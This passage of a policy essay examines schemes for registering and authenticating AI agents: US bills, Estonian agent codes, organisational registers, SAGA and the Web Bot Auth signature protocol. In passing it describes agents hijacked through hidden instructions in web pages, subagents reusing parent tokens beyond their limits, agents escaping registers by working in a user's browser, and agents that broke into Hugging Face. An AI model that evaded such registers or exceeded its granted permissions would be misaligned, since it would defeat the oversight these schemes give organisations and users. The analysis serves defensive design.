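The bill requires providers, defined as anyone who operates or offers a CUA, to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before their agents can represent anyone. That rule was in the June draft, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing in July, describes the same sequence, in which a provider registers first and then gets access to the platforms' "covered interfaces". The FTC's entry would therefore lead only to a company, and an investigator who wanted to find Dana or a particular agent would have to ask that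 company.

The most important duty for registered providers is that a CUA must act in its user's best interests as well as on the user's behalf. Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to strain businesses that rely on behavioural advertising and user profiling, and to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or corporate sponsorship. An agent acting only in its user's interests might ignore advertisements and impulse offers and choose by price and efficiency, in which case sellers would try to influence the agents instead of their users.

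The bill gives the work on technical standards to NIST. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, postponed the question of agents that come from outside an organisation. A CUA visiting a platform is such an agent, so the bill would push NIST to address the question it had postponed.

Under the bill, certification creates a rebuttable presumption, which a regulator or court accepts as true until someone produces good enough evidence against it. A platform or user who challenged a certified provider would have to produce that evidence. This is a reasonable compromise given the record of TRUSTe's privacy seals. Making the certificate conclusive would protect whoever found the laxest certifier, and giving it no legal weight would leave honest providers with little reason to pay for one.

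The FTC could also deregister a provider that breaks the rules. If the subagent that reserved 300 seats belonged to a registered provider with two million customers, deregistration could end guaranteed access for all of them, and the FTC would surely hesitate to do that over one faulty agent. Deregistration would also take far longer than the airline has. The provider would still be responsible for stopping the subagent in time, as it is under the private registries. The FTC's power matters more when a provider repeatedly fails to stop its faulty agents.

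The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it hasn't passed the bill by then, the bill lapses and a senator has to introduce it again.

### Why anyone would register

Hadfield would enforce registration by having counterparties check for it, and Werbach would reward it with limited liability. The AI AGENT Act instead rewards providers that register by giving their agents access to platforms that might otherwise block them. Platforms that earn money from advertising have good reason to block agents that ignore advertisements.

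The reward's value depends on how well platforms can keep out unregistered agents, and the bill doesn't supply the technology to detect them. Suppose a provider's unregistered agents complete 95 of every 100 purchases they attempt, because the platform mostly takes them for people. Registration can add at most 5 purchases, and the provider would have to accept the duty of best interests, and perhaps give up its advertising income, to get them. If the platform catches most unregistered agents and only 10 purchases in 100 succeed, registration can add up to 90, and nearly every provider will want it.

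It may also give platforms a better excuse to block unregistered agents, since they would have to admit registered ones. That could be hard on people who run open-source agents on their own computers. A provider is anyone who operates or offers a CUA, so Dana might have to register with the FTC as the provider of the agent on her own laptop to get the guarantee, and few people will do that to buy a plane ticket.

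Estonia offers people who register a less tangible benefit, which is a way to show that an action was their agent's and not their own. This could help in a dispute, but how much depends on the liability rules, which Lepasepp and Paavle list among the unsolved problems. If Dana is liable for whatever her agent does, proving that the agent did it gains her little. If she isn't, she has an incentive to do questionable things herself under the agent's code and blame the software. A liability rule would have to fall somewhere between these, for example by making her liable for anything the agent does within the permissions she granted.

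The June plan had a better incentive because it offered people control over their agents. Being able to let an agent prepare a payment but not send it would give them a selfish reason to get a code, whatever they thought of accountability. The state could add access as a second incentive by admitting agents to its own portals only under a code. Ilves's description of the accountant suggests that the scheme would work best there, because Estonians already use delegated rights in those portals.

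### What neither register reaches

Both schemes assume that an agent identifies itself as one, either with its own agent code or by using an interface for agents. The largest gap in both is agents that operate the user's own browser.

Suppose Dana signs in to the airline's website and then lets an agent on her laptop take over the mouse. The requests come from her home IP address, in her browser, in the session she opened. The Estonian code doesn't help here, because the agent never presents it. The AI AGENT Act doesn't help either, because the agent needs no special interface and its provider can do without the guarantee of access. Under either scheme, the airline's log records the requests as Dana's. This arrangement isn't rare, since several of the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed send browser-like traffic from home or local addresses.

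| Case | Estonian agent code | US AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's agent prepares a tax return under its own code | Covered, once the portal accepts codes | Not covered |
| A registered provider's agent shops on a large platform | Only if the user has a code and the platform accepts it | Covered |
| A company's agent orders office supplies | Not in the first stage | Apparently not, since individuals designate CUAs |
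| An agent works in its user's signed-in browser | Not covered | Not covered |
| An agent has no owner | Not covered | Not covered |

A properly authenticated action under an Estonian agent code is good evidence that software performed it, but an action under an ordinary personal code is no evidence that a person did, because registration is optional and an agent may have used its owner's login. The bill would therefore only partly achieve its stated purpose of telling the two apart. An Estonian who wanted to pass off an agent's work as their own could leave the agent unregistered, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would have had no reason to sign up for either register.

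A company's own agents fall outside both schemes for now, though another US proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is concerned with them.

Foreign agents are a further difficulty for national registers. An Estonian hotel can't treat a missing code as suspicious, because some of the agents that visit it belong to Americans, most of whom have no Estonian code. An American platform has the same problem with foreign providers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, is the obvious place to look for a common scheme, and it has begun to discuss how to establish trust in agents.

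*Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world* (Précsényi, 2026), a talk at an ITU workshop in March 2026, describes a "delegation gap" in the law. The law recognises people and organisations as its subjects. AI agents have "subject-like characteristics" but no legal capacity, so when an agent makes a commitment and something goes wrong, it is unclear whom the commitment binds. In ordinary life, a power of attorney fills this gap by showing a stranger that one person may act for another and within what limits. Précsényi's slides list the digital equivalent for agents as missing, and he looks to technical standards for a remedy. This is one speaker's view, and an ITU standard would come much later. Estonia's records of who may act for whom are probably the closest thing to a digital power of attorney in everyday use, but they work because every Estonian office and bank already relies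 on the same set of numbers, and no such set exists between countries.

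## The case for each organisation registering its own agents and their permissions

A government register misses any agent that can work without registering, and most agents can. Working unregistered is much harder inside an organisation's own network, where software can do little without credentials. The organisation can refuse credentials to any agent that isn't on its register. Supporters of local registers think this power matters more than how many agents a register covers.

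The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry that ties each agent to an authorised role. It also recommends that they periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it.

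Under this rule, an unregistered agent can't open the mailbox or log in to the database, so nobody has to offer limited liability or guaranteed platform access as a reason to register. The organisation's own security team also reads the register, and it can know about a $900 limit without weakening anyone's bargaining position.

Most organisations aren't ready to apply the rule. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest use shared keys or let agents use staff credentials. An agent with an employee's login passes the check as that employee, so a register can't block an organisation's agents until they have separate credentials.

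### How an organisation records and conveys permissions

Suppose Dana is flying to Lisbon for work this time, and her employer runs the travel agent on its own servers. The agent can still spend up to $900, now on the company card. The employer's security team wants a permission report on the agent but has to gather the information from several systems.

One of them establishes which program is running. Many companies already do this for ordinary software with SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a name such as spiffe://employer.example/travel-agent. SPIRE, the software that issues credentials for these names, runs a small program on every machine. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, SPIRE checks facts about any program that asks for a credential, such as the account it runs under and the fingerprint of its software package. These must match the facts that the employer registered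 for the travel agent, so another program on the same machine can't get the travel agent's certificate just by asking. The certificate is short-lived, and the travel agent can use it to prove its name to other services.

The certificate gives the travel agent a name but no permissions. It also stays valid if the agent reads a malicious web page and follows the instructions hidden there.

Permissions usually come from OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. An OAuth token carries "scopes", short labels such as "calendar.read". The easiest way to give the agent access is to let it use Dana's token, but then the calendar's log shows only Dana. A delegation token avoids this. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential together with Dana's token, and gets back a new token. The new token's "sub" field names Dana, whose authority the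 agent is using, and its "act" field names the agent.

This works well for one step of delegation, but subagents add more steps. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If the travel agent's token has the scope "payments.write" and the subagent's has "purchase.create", a program can't check whether the subagent's permission is narrower, as it should be.

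Agents can also describe themselves to one another. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes an agent card. This is a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, its skills and how to authenticate to it. The card that Chan and colleagues proposed was much fuller and would also have named the people and companies behind the agent. The publisher can sign an A2A card so that readers can detect tampering, but no third party checks whether the contents are true.

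### Declared, granted and effective permissions

These systems can hold different information about the same agent. Its declared permissions are those listed on its card or register entry. Its granted permissions are those its credentials allow. Its effective permissions are everything it can actually bring about, including through its tools and through other agents that trust it.

Suppose the travel agent's card lists one skill, "book flights". Its token allows any payment on the company's payment card, because the payment system has no narrower scope. The agent starts a subagent and gives it a copy of both the agent's card and the token. The subagent looks like a flight booker but could buy $5,000 of gift cards. The $900 limit exists only in the instruction Dana typed, which the model will probably follow.

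Whether a permission report catches any of this depends on where the report gets its information:

| What is true of the agents | Report copied from the card | Report drawn from token records |
|---|---|---|
| The travel agent can charge the card for anything | Missed | Caught |
| No system enforces the $900 limit | Missed | Caught, if the report also records the intended limit |
| The subagent holds a copy of its parent's token | Missed | Missed |
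| The subagent requested its own token, with the same scope | Missed | Caught |
| The travel agent can get a finance agent to raise the card's limit | Missed | Missed |

A report copied from the card is therefore nearly useless to a security team. It is worth having if it is drawn from token records, mainly because the team can then see where an agent described as able to "book flights" has permission to make "any payment", before anyone exploits the gap.

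To catch the inherited token, the employer has to make copies useless. It can tie each token to a secret key that only the travel agent holds, and require a fresh signature made with that key for every request. The subagent then has to ask for its own token, which creates a record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that any delegation an agent makes without approval have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. But if the travel agent also gives the subagent its secret key, the records again show only one agent.

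Effective permissions are the hardest to report because no single system grants them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends requests through the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action. Otsuka and colleagues find a similar weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. An agent that logs in to an MCP server gets access to every tool there, with no separate check for each. A team that connects an agent to read invoices might not realise that it can also approve them.

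### How SAGA enrols an agent

A register can also issue the keys that agents need to contact one another, so that enrolling and getting access become one process. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested such a system. They designed it for agents on people's own devices, but an employer could run one for its staff. A central operator keeps the register, and enrolment goes as follows:

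1. Dana opens an account under her email address, with a passphrase and a certificate for her signing key. An outside service confirms that she is human, which is meant to stop agents from registering other agents.
2. She names her agent and records its device and network address.
3. She creates the agent's keys: a pair for encrypted connections, a long-term pair for access control and a batch of one-time pairs. The private halves stay with the agent.
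4. She writes a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact hers and how many one-time keys each of them may have.
5. She signs the agent's details and public keys, and submits everything. The operator checks that the name and address are unique and the signatures valid, stores the entry and returns a signed confirmation.

To contact Dana's agent, a colleague's calendar agent requests one of these one-time keys from the operator. The operator checks Dana's policy, sends the key and reduces the calendar agent's allowance by one. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and Dana's agent issues an access token that expires after a set time or number of requests. From then on they communicate directly.

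A higher request limit saves time but weakens security. If each token allows Q requests, an agent making m requests must contact the operator m/Q times, rounded up. Each contact takes one network round trip plus about 7 milliseconds of cryptography. With a round trip of 93 milliseconds, these contacts add one second to 100 requests at Q = 10 and a tenth of a second at Q = 100. But at Q = 100, an attacker who hijacks the calendar agent just after it gets a token can make 100 requests, instead of 10, before the operator can refuse it another key.

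The design adds too little delay for speed to be a serious objection. Syros and colleagues put the added time at 0.165 seconds with Q = 10 and the agents and operator on three continents, on tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

They also tested SAGA against eight kinds of attack. It blocked seven, including attempts with expired tokens and with tokens that belonged to another agent. In the eighth, the attacker's agent had a valid token and could misuse it until it ran out. A hijacked agent also has a valid token, so SAGA can limit the damage it does but not prevent it.

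Copies remain a problem. If Dana's agent copies itself, the copy can't register, but it can use its parent's keys. Syros and colleagues observe that the copy can do no more than its parent could, which is a reasonable limit on the harm. But the register lists only one agent, so an investigator can't tell from it which of the two acted.

SAGA's contact policy also covers only part of what a permission report should. It controls who may contact an agent and how often, not what the agent may spend. It could keep strangers away from Dana's travel agent but wouldn't stop that agent from making a $940 purchase.

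### A register in commercial use

Microsoft sells employers an agent register as part of Agent 365, which went on general sale in May 2026. When announcing the product, Microsoft (2025) argued that companies losing track of their agents should start with a register that acts as a "single source of truth".

According to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, Agent 365 lists all the agents in an organisation, including those from other makers, while a separate product, Entra, manages their identities and access. Microsoft says an entry can include an agent's capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions. An administrator can block or remove an agent, or assign it a new owner if its creator has left the company.

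Semperis, an identity security company, has published a walk-through of registration. The person or program registering an agent supplies a display name, the agent's Entra identity number, its owners, its creator and two dates. If they leave out the identity number, the register still creates the entry, but without linking it to an Entra identity. A security team could therefore list every agent and still be unable to apply Entra's access rules to some of them.

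Large companies can't approve every agent by hand, so Microsoft Entra has "blueprints", templates for whole classes of agents. Microsoft says an administrator approves a blueprint once, every agent made from it inherits its permissions, and disabling it shuts them all down. Short-lived subagents could then each have an identity without waiting for approval. But a blueprint also spreads mistakes. If a travel blueprint allows any card payment, every agent made from it gets that permission.

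Microsoft has also shown how much power the operator of such a register has. It replaced the interface that programs used to register agents, and warned in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that agents registered only through the old one would stop functioning unless customers registered them again by June 15, 2026. No government register of agents can yet enforce such a deadline. But this deadline came from the software's maker, not from the employers who depended on the agents.

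### The US government's interest

The Stop Rogue AI Act would encourage organisations across the US to keep registers of this kind. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on September 9, 2026. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes standards that NIST would write for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, listing them in a continuous inventory, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access at any time. Verification would have to rest on more than "a vendor's word", so an agent card without supporting evidence would presumably not be enough.

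NIST would have a year to write the standards after the bill became law. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that they would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Voluntary standards can't license every agent, so Gottheimer overstates the bill when he says, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The bill would have more effect through procurement, since a software company that sells to the government may find it easier to keep one inventory for its whole business than a separate one for federal work.

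The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two domain name companies, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting agent-discovery methods built on the domain name system. These companies know the technical problem well, but they would also gain customers from the standards. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

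On August 10, 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, called for a common identity system covering people, devices and AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares what he wants for agents to a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the US government had no such system across agencies, and that his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

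He starts from "zero trust", a security approach in which a network checks every request, even those from inside it, and gives each user as little access as possible. Agents are hard to fit into this approach because people want to give them all the access they might need to work alone. Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that federal access systems are built for requests from humans, who log in and click at human speed.

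Giving an agent a birth certificate wouldn't stop it from having too much access. Cossa seems to recognise this, since he pairs identity with detailed rules about which data each person, device or agent can reach. Those rules would supply most of the information a permission report needs.

### Objections to permission reports

The most practical objection is that reports go out of date. If someone approves the travel agent in January and a colleague lets it book hotels in March, the January report no longer covers everything the agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that access checks can have the same problem. If a system checks permissions only when an agent starts, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after it should have ended.

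An organisation can mostly fix this by generating the report from live token records and letting tokens expire quickly. But people still have to enter each agent's purpose and owner and keep them current. Microsoft's register can flag an agent whose owner has left, but it is harder to detect when an owner who is still there has forgotten why the agent needs the company card.

A full list of permissions would also help attackers choose which agents to target. Someone who steals the employer's list can single out the travel agent with unlimited use of the card. Otsuka and colleagues raise a related concern about MCP, where an agent may see descriptions of tools that it has no reason to know about. Hidden instructions in a web page can then direct the agent to those tools.

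This argument is strong against publishing permissions on agent cards, but weaker against a private report. An attacker inside the network can often discover an agent's permissions by trying them, while a security team without a list may learn about them only after an attack. The team can also restrict access to the list. Microsoft requires a special role for viewing all agents, and an employer would be wise not to give that role to an agent.

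The objection that a local register covers nothing outside its own network is harder to answer. It applies even on the employer's premises if an employee installs an agent on a work laptop and lets it use their login. Microsoft acknowledges that such agents can read files and run code without touching the employer's managed cloud services. Its answer is to search the devices, and Microsoft (2026) describes tools for finding and blocking agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw and later adding others such as Claude Code. The tools won't find an agent on the employee's home computer, where it may be able to open the same work email.

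Intruders don't register their agents with the organisations they break into. Gottheimer's office cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but a register at Hugging Face would not have listed OpenAI's agents. It might have helped staff notice activity that didn't match any known agent, unless the intruders had stolen a known agent's credentials. A register at OpenAI could have recorded what those agents had permission to reach, which is useful to an investigator, but a record alone wouldn't have stopped the agents.

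### Pooling the reports

If organisations sent their permission reports to a central register, a regulator could search all of them at once. Suppose 400 companies use the same booking tool and an attacker takes it over. The regulator could find all 400 in minutes and see which of their agents can make payments. If each company kept only its own register, the regulator would have to publish a warning and hope that each company checks.

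However, pooling the reports strengthens the other objections. A report that was accurate when the company sent it can go out of date in someone else's database, and a thief would get maps of 400 networks instead of one. The entries would also be hard to compare, because "payments.write" may mean a $50 limit at one company and no limit at another.

Some proposals pool less information. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, argues that private directories work within one platform but not between organisations, and proposes shared infrastructure for finding and checking agents. Registrars would check an applicant's evidence, a Root service would accept and sign each version of an agent's identity, and authorised Discovery services would answer searches within their own fields. A Discovery service approved only for manufacturing, for example, couldn't list medical agents. A stranger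 could confirm that an agent's identity is current and that a recognised authority accepted it, but couldn't see how much the agent's employer allows it to spend.

It seems sensible for each organisation to keep the detailed permissions of its own agents, since they are most useful to the organisation that grants them and safest there. A common format, such as one NIST might write under the Stop Rogue AI Act, would let an investigator request the relevant entries after an incident and read them without learning each company's terminology. Regulators would lose the ability to search 400 companies quickly, unless each company's register supported narrow queries, such as whether the company uses a particular tool.

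The airline in Dana's case needs much less information than either kind of register holds. It has to decide whether to serve a request from a subagent it has never dealt with, and it can't see her employer's register. Unless the two companies already have an arrangement, the airline must rely on what the subagent sends with its request.

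## The case for voluntary signatures on web traffic

Most of what the subagent sends the airline today, including the User-Agent string, is text that any other program could send. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose adding a signature that other programs can't forge. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Under their protocol, Web Bot Auth, a provider signs its agents' requests, and any website can check the signatures against the provider's published key. Signing is voluntary, and each site decides how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

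They argue that honest agents gain from being recognisable. Suppose someone floods the airline with fare searches from rented cloud computers, and the airline blocks all the cloud company's addresses. That would also block Dana's agent if it ran on the same cloud, even though it made only four searches. If the agent signed its requests, the airline could exempt it or give it its own limit. The provider would also be safer from impostors, because a scraper that copied its name couldn't produce its signature. According to the IETF's minutes (2025) of a November meeting, the engineer Martin Thomson described the problem similarly, as one of reputation and of being able to offer bots better service.

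Meunier and Major wanted the protocol to be simple for both sides and to work between parties that have never dealt with each other. The second condition rules out passwords, since an agent that visits a million websites would need a separate agreement with each one.

These aims are more modest than those of the accountability advocates. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can swap one identity for another, and say that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

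### One signed request

A public-key signature uses a pair of matching keys. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software computes a signature from the private key and the message, and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message. Nobody can feasibly make a valid signature without the private key. The airline needs only the public key, so a thief who breaks into its systems finds nothing that would help them pose as the travel agent. A password would be less safe because the airline would have to receive it.

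Suppose the provider of Dana's agent owns the domain travel-agent.example. At 3 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026, the agent requests the airline's page of fares from Chicago to Lisbon. The request might look like this, with the long values shortened and one header split over several lines:

```
GET /fares/chicago-lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel-agent.example"
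Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796137200;expires=1796137260;
    keyid="Qm3x...7tA";nonce="c81V...Jw";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zk9c...Pw==:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the address where the site can find the provider's keys. The Signature header holds the signature itself, and Signature-Input describes what the signature covers and how to check it:

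| Part | The travel agent's value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | airline.example | Ties the signature to one website |
| @method and @path (optional) | GET, /fares/chicago-lisbon | Tie it to reading one page |
| signature-agent | The provider's address | Stops anyone from substituting another address |
| created and expires | 3:00 and 3:01 p.m., in seconds since 1970 | Limit how long the signature is valid |
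| keyid | The key's thumbprint, a short code computed from the public key | Shows the site which key to use |
| nonce (optional) | A random value | Helps the site notice a repeated signature |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as belonging to this protocol |

To sign, the agent's software writes out the covered components and their values as lines of text, adds the other parameters, and computes the signature from that text. The airline's server then does the following:

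1. It reads the three signature headers and checks the tag.
2. It looks in its own storage for a key that has this thumbprint and came from travel-agent.example.
3. If it has none, it downloads the provider's key directory, a file at a standard path on travel-agent.example. It must not automatically follow redirects, and it should limit the file's size and the waiting time, because a stranger chose the address.
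4. It picks the key in the directory that matches the thumbprint.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, checks the signature against the key and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.
6. It applies its own policy, such as a limit on searches per minute for this provider.

The server can save the directory and reuse it, so most requests don't require a download. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat a failed check differently from one they couldn't complete, for example because the provider's directory was offline. In their view, neither an incomplete check nor a missing signature is evidence of bad intent.

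A careless site can still blame the wrong agent. Suppose a scraper once visited the airline under its own address, scraper.example, and the airline stored the scraper's public key. The scraper returns and signs with the same key, but gives travel-agent.example as its address. If the airline searches its stored keys by thumbprint alone, it finds the scraper's key, sees that the signature is valid and records the visit as the travel agent's. The provider that runs travel-agent.example can't detect this, because the airline never contacts that provider's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

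At the November 2025 meeting, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related concern that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The scraper could list the travel agent's key in its own directory, but it would gain little under the current draft. Every signature must now cover the Signature-Agent address, so the scraper can't put its own address on the travel agent's requests without breaking the signature.

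### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that the covered parts of the request were signed by someone who holds the private key for a public key published at travel-agent.example. It can also connect this request with earlier ones under the same address. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the airline still doesn't know who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to make the request.

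A fraudster could register a domain that resembles a well-known travel company's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature ties each request to the domain, but an airline receiving the requests still has to find out who owns the domain.

A hijacked agent can also produce valid signatures, because the provider's infrastructure signs whatever the agent sends. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) accepts that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It introduces a system that keeps checking whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site replies that they have sent too many requests.

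The subagent's signature doesn't show whether Dana authorised the purchase. The request doesn't include Dana's limit, so the signature would be just as valid on a $940 purchase as on a $640 one.

A recognisable address is still enough for much of what website operators want. Meunier and Major examine eight uses that engineers have suggested and find that six need only the address. These six include limiting each visitor's requests, setting access rules and grouping log entries by visitor. The other two, matching a crawler to its name in robots.txt and reading extra signed information about a bot, also require the site to establish which domain the key belongs to.

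The protocol is weaker at describing chains of agents. Suppose Dana's agent sends its request through a remote browser that another company runs. Both can sign, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The airline then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification, so a subagent's signature can't show that Dana's agent sent the subagent.

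### Copied signatures

In the example, the agent signed the site's name, the method and the path. The draft also allowed a signature that covered only the site's name and the provider's address. Anyone who saw such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site.

For instance, an attacker who could read the airline's logs as requests came in might copy the signature from Dana's fare search and attach it to 300 seat reservations. Until the signature expired, the airline would blame the travel agent's provider. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which would be very long for a signature that anyone can reuse.

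If the signature covers the method and path, the copy can only be used to read the same fares page, which is hardly worth an attacker's trouble. A purchase needs more protection, because the passenger's name and card details are in the body of the request, which none of the components in the table covers. The agent has to add a digest, a short code computed from the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major don't require this because, they say, most automated traffic only fetches pages. This is reasonable for crawlers, but an agent that spends money should surely sign the body by default.

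The airline can also store every nonce it has seen and reject a signature that arrives twice, but all of its servers then have to share that record. In Meunier and Major's August 2026 draft, agents were supposed to include a nonce. The September version adds no requirement of its own and defers to the general standard for signed web messages. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare's verifier doesn't check nonces, and Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. An attacker would then have a minute to reuse a signature instead of a day, though software can send a lot of requests in that time.

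Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote that he and Hoyland worried that the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail. But many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives visitors' connections and forwards their requests over its own connections, so these sites couldn't easily check a signature tied to the visitor's connection. Meunier and Major put the signature in the request itself partly so that it can pass through proxies intact.

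### Stolen keys

Any key can leak without its owner noticing, so a provider should replace its keys from time to time. It adds the new key to its directory, starts using it and later removes the old one. The airline still recognises the agent because the address, not the key, identifies it.

Replacing a stolen key works the same way but is more urgent, and the protocol cannot revoke the old key. Suppose the airline downloads the directory at 9:00 and may keep it for 24 hours, the period in the draft's example. A thief takes the private key at 9:30, and the provider notices and removes the matching public key from the directory at 9:35. The airline may continue to accept the thief's requests until 9:00 the next morning, and the provider cannot use the protocol to warn it.

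Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster. But short lifetimes help only against someone who has copied a signature, because a thief who has the key can keep signing new requests.

The provider could instead tell sites to download the directory every ten minutes, but sites would then make more downloads and depend more on the directory being online. Under the draft, a site must not discard its stored keys just because a download fails, since otherwise a provider's outage would make all of its agents unverifiable at once. The rule is sensible, but a thief who could also knock the directory offline might keep a stolen key working for longer.

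### Should a key identify a person?

The August draft said that a signing key "MUST NOT" be tied to a specific human. In September, Meunier and Major turned this rule into guidance. They still warn that a personal key exposes its owner's identity and makes tracking easier. They suggest using keys that represent a role, a company or a piece of software instead.

The change matters most to people who run their own agents. If Dana's agent ran on her laptop, she could publish a key on her personal website and sign with it. On every request, the airline and the hotel would then see the same address, which leads to her. That would be worse for her privacy than cookies, which she can delete.

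If Dana uses a provider's agent, her requests carry the same address as those of all its other customers. This protects her privacy but makes the signature less useful to an investigator. If her subagent reserves 300 seats, the airline can complain to the provider or block the address, but it can't use the signature to find her or to block only her. The provider therefore has a good reason to stop faulty agents quickly, since one of them can get all its customers blocked. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty for websites, whose servers see the intermediaries and not the millions of people the agents act for.

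### The working group

Engineers first presented the idea to the IETF at a session in Madrid in July 2025. The IETF's agenda (2025) listed speakers from Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI, the BBC and the web hosting company Vercel, so the speakers represented both companies that send bots and companies that receive them. The IETF's *Web Bot Authentication* records that some participants had doubts about the work's scope and feasibility. The organisers revised the proposed charter, and the IETF formed the working group that October.

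The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, asks the group to standardise ways for bots to authenticate themselves to websites that mainly serve people, and to provide more information about their operators. It covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers that collect training data and agents acting for users. It excludes:

- authenticating the user behind an agent
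- tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots
- defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do
- telling bots that don't take part from other visitors
- authentication for interfaces that only software uses, including those between agents

These limits give the group a task it can finish, but leave out much of what an overseer would want to know. They also divide Dana's trip oddly, because the protocol is meant for an agent that uses the airline's website but not for one that books through an interface the airline built for software.

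The group's first months were difficult. In November 2025, Rescorla, Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked the group to define its use cases first. Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, would be better and cheaper. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to the background. By July 2026, the IETF's agenda (2026) gave 40 minutes each to the signature draft and Anonymous Bot Authentication, the rival proposal from Rescorla and Barnes.

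The group missed its deadlines. The IETF's *WG Review* (2025) set an April 2026 deadline for sending two specifications to the IETF's steering group, one for authentication and one for the extra information about bots. Operational guidance was due in August. The group didn't adopt the signature draft until September 1, 2026, and adoption only means that the group has agreed to work on it. The IETF's history of the draft lists no later version, so the protocol apparently remained an early draft after the November 2026 meeting. The draft expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

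### Who signs and who checks

Companies have started signing traffic without waiting for the standard, but few agents sign so far. Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent did, though their finding is now almost a year old and doesn't cover search engines' crawlers.

Other developers can use ready-made code. Meunier and Major list signing tools for several programming languages, a Chrome extension and a project for verified AI agents from the security company HUMAN. For websites, they list software that checks signatures on the web server programs Apache and Caddy and on Cloudflare's own platform. The list doesn't show how many people use these tools, but a small hotel running Apache could check signatures itself.

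Cloudflare is the main verifier whose practice is documented in any detail. The *web-bot-auth* explainer reports that Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot management products, and accepts only one signature algorithm, Ed25519. Meunier and Major's draft also allows others, including the older RSA algorithm, and gives worked examples of RSA signatures. An agent that signs with RSA would conform to the draft but fail Cloudflare's check.

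Agents could sign a very large amount of web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that machines make 57.4% of requests. Both figures count all bots, whether or not they sign, so they don't measure how far signing has spread.

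Large operators have less reason to adopt signatures quickly, because sites can already recognise many of them. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, which runs a large public web crawler, pointed out on the group's mailing list in December 2025 that lists of IP addresses are easily available for many of the larger good bots. Lindahl's message included 16 such lists from nine operators, among them Google, OpenAI and Apple. An IP list is weaker evidence than a signature, but it may be enough for a site that only wants to admit Google's search crawler. Signatures should help smaller providers more, since those providers often share rented IP addresses with strangers.

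### Do signatures create gatekeepers?

A signature can't make a website trust a small provider. If a three-person company signs its agent's requests to an airline, the airline learns that they come from a domain it has never heard of. It has no reason to trust that domain, and its staff don't have time to research every new one. In practice, someone has to keep a list of agents worth admitting, and whoever keeps it gains power over everyone else.

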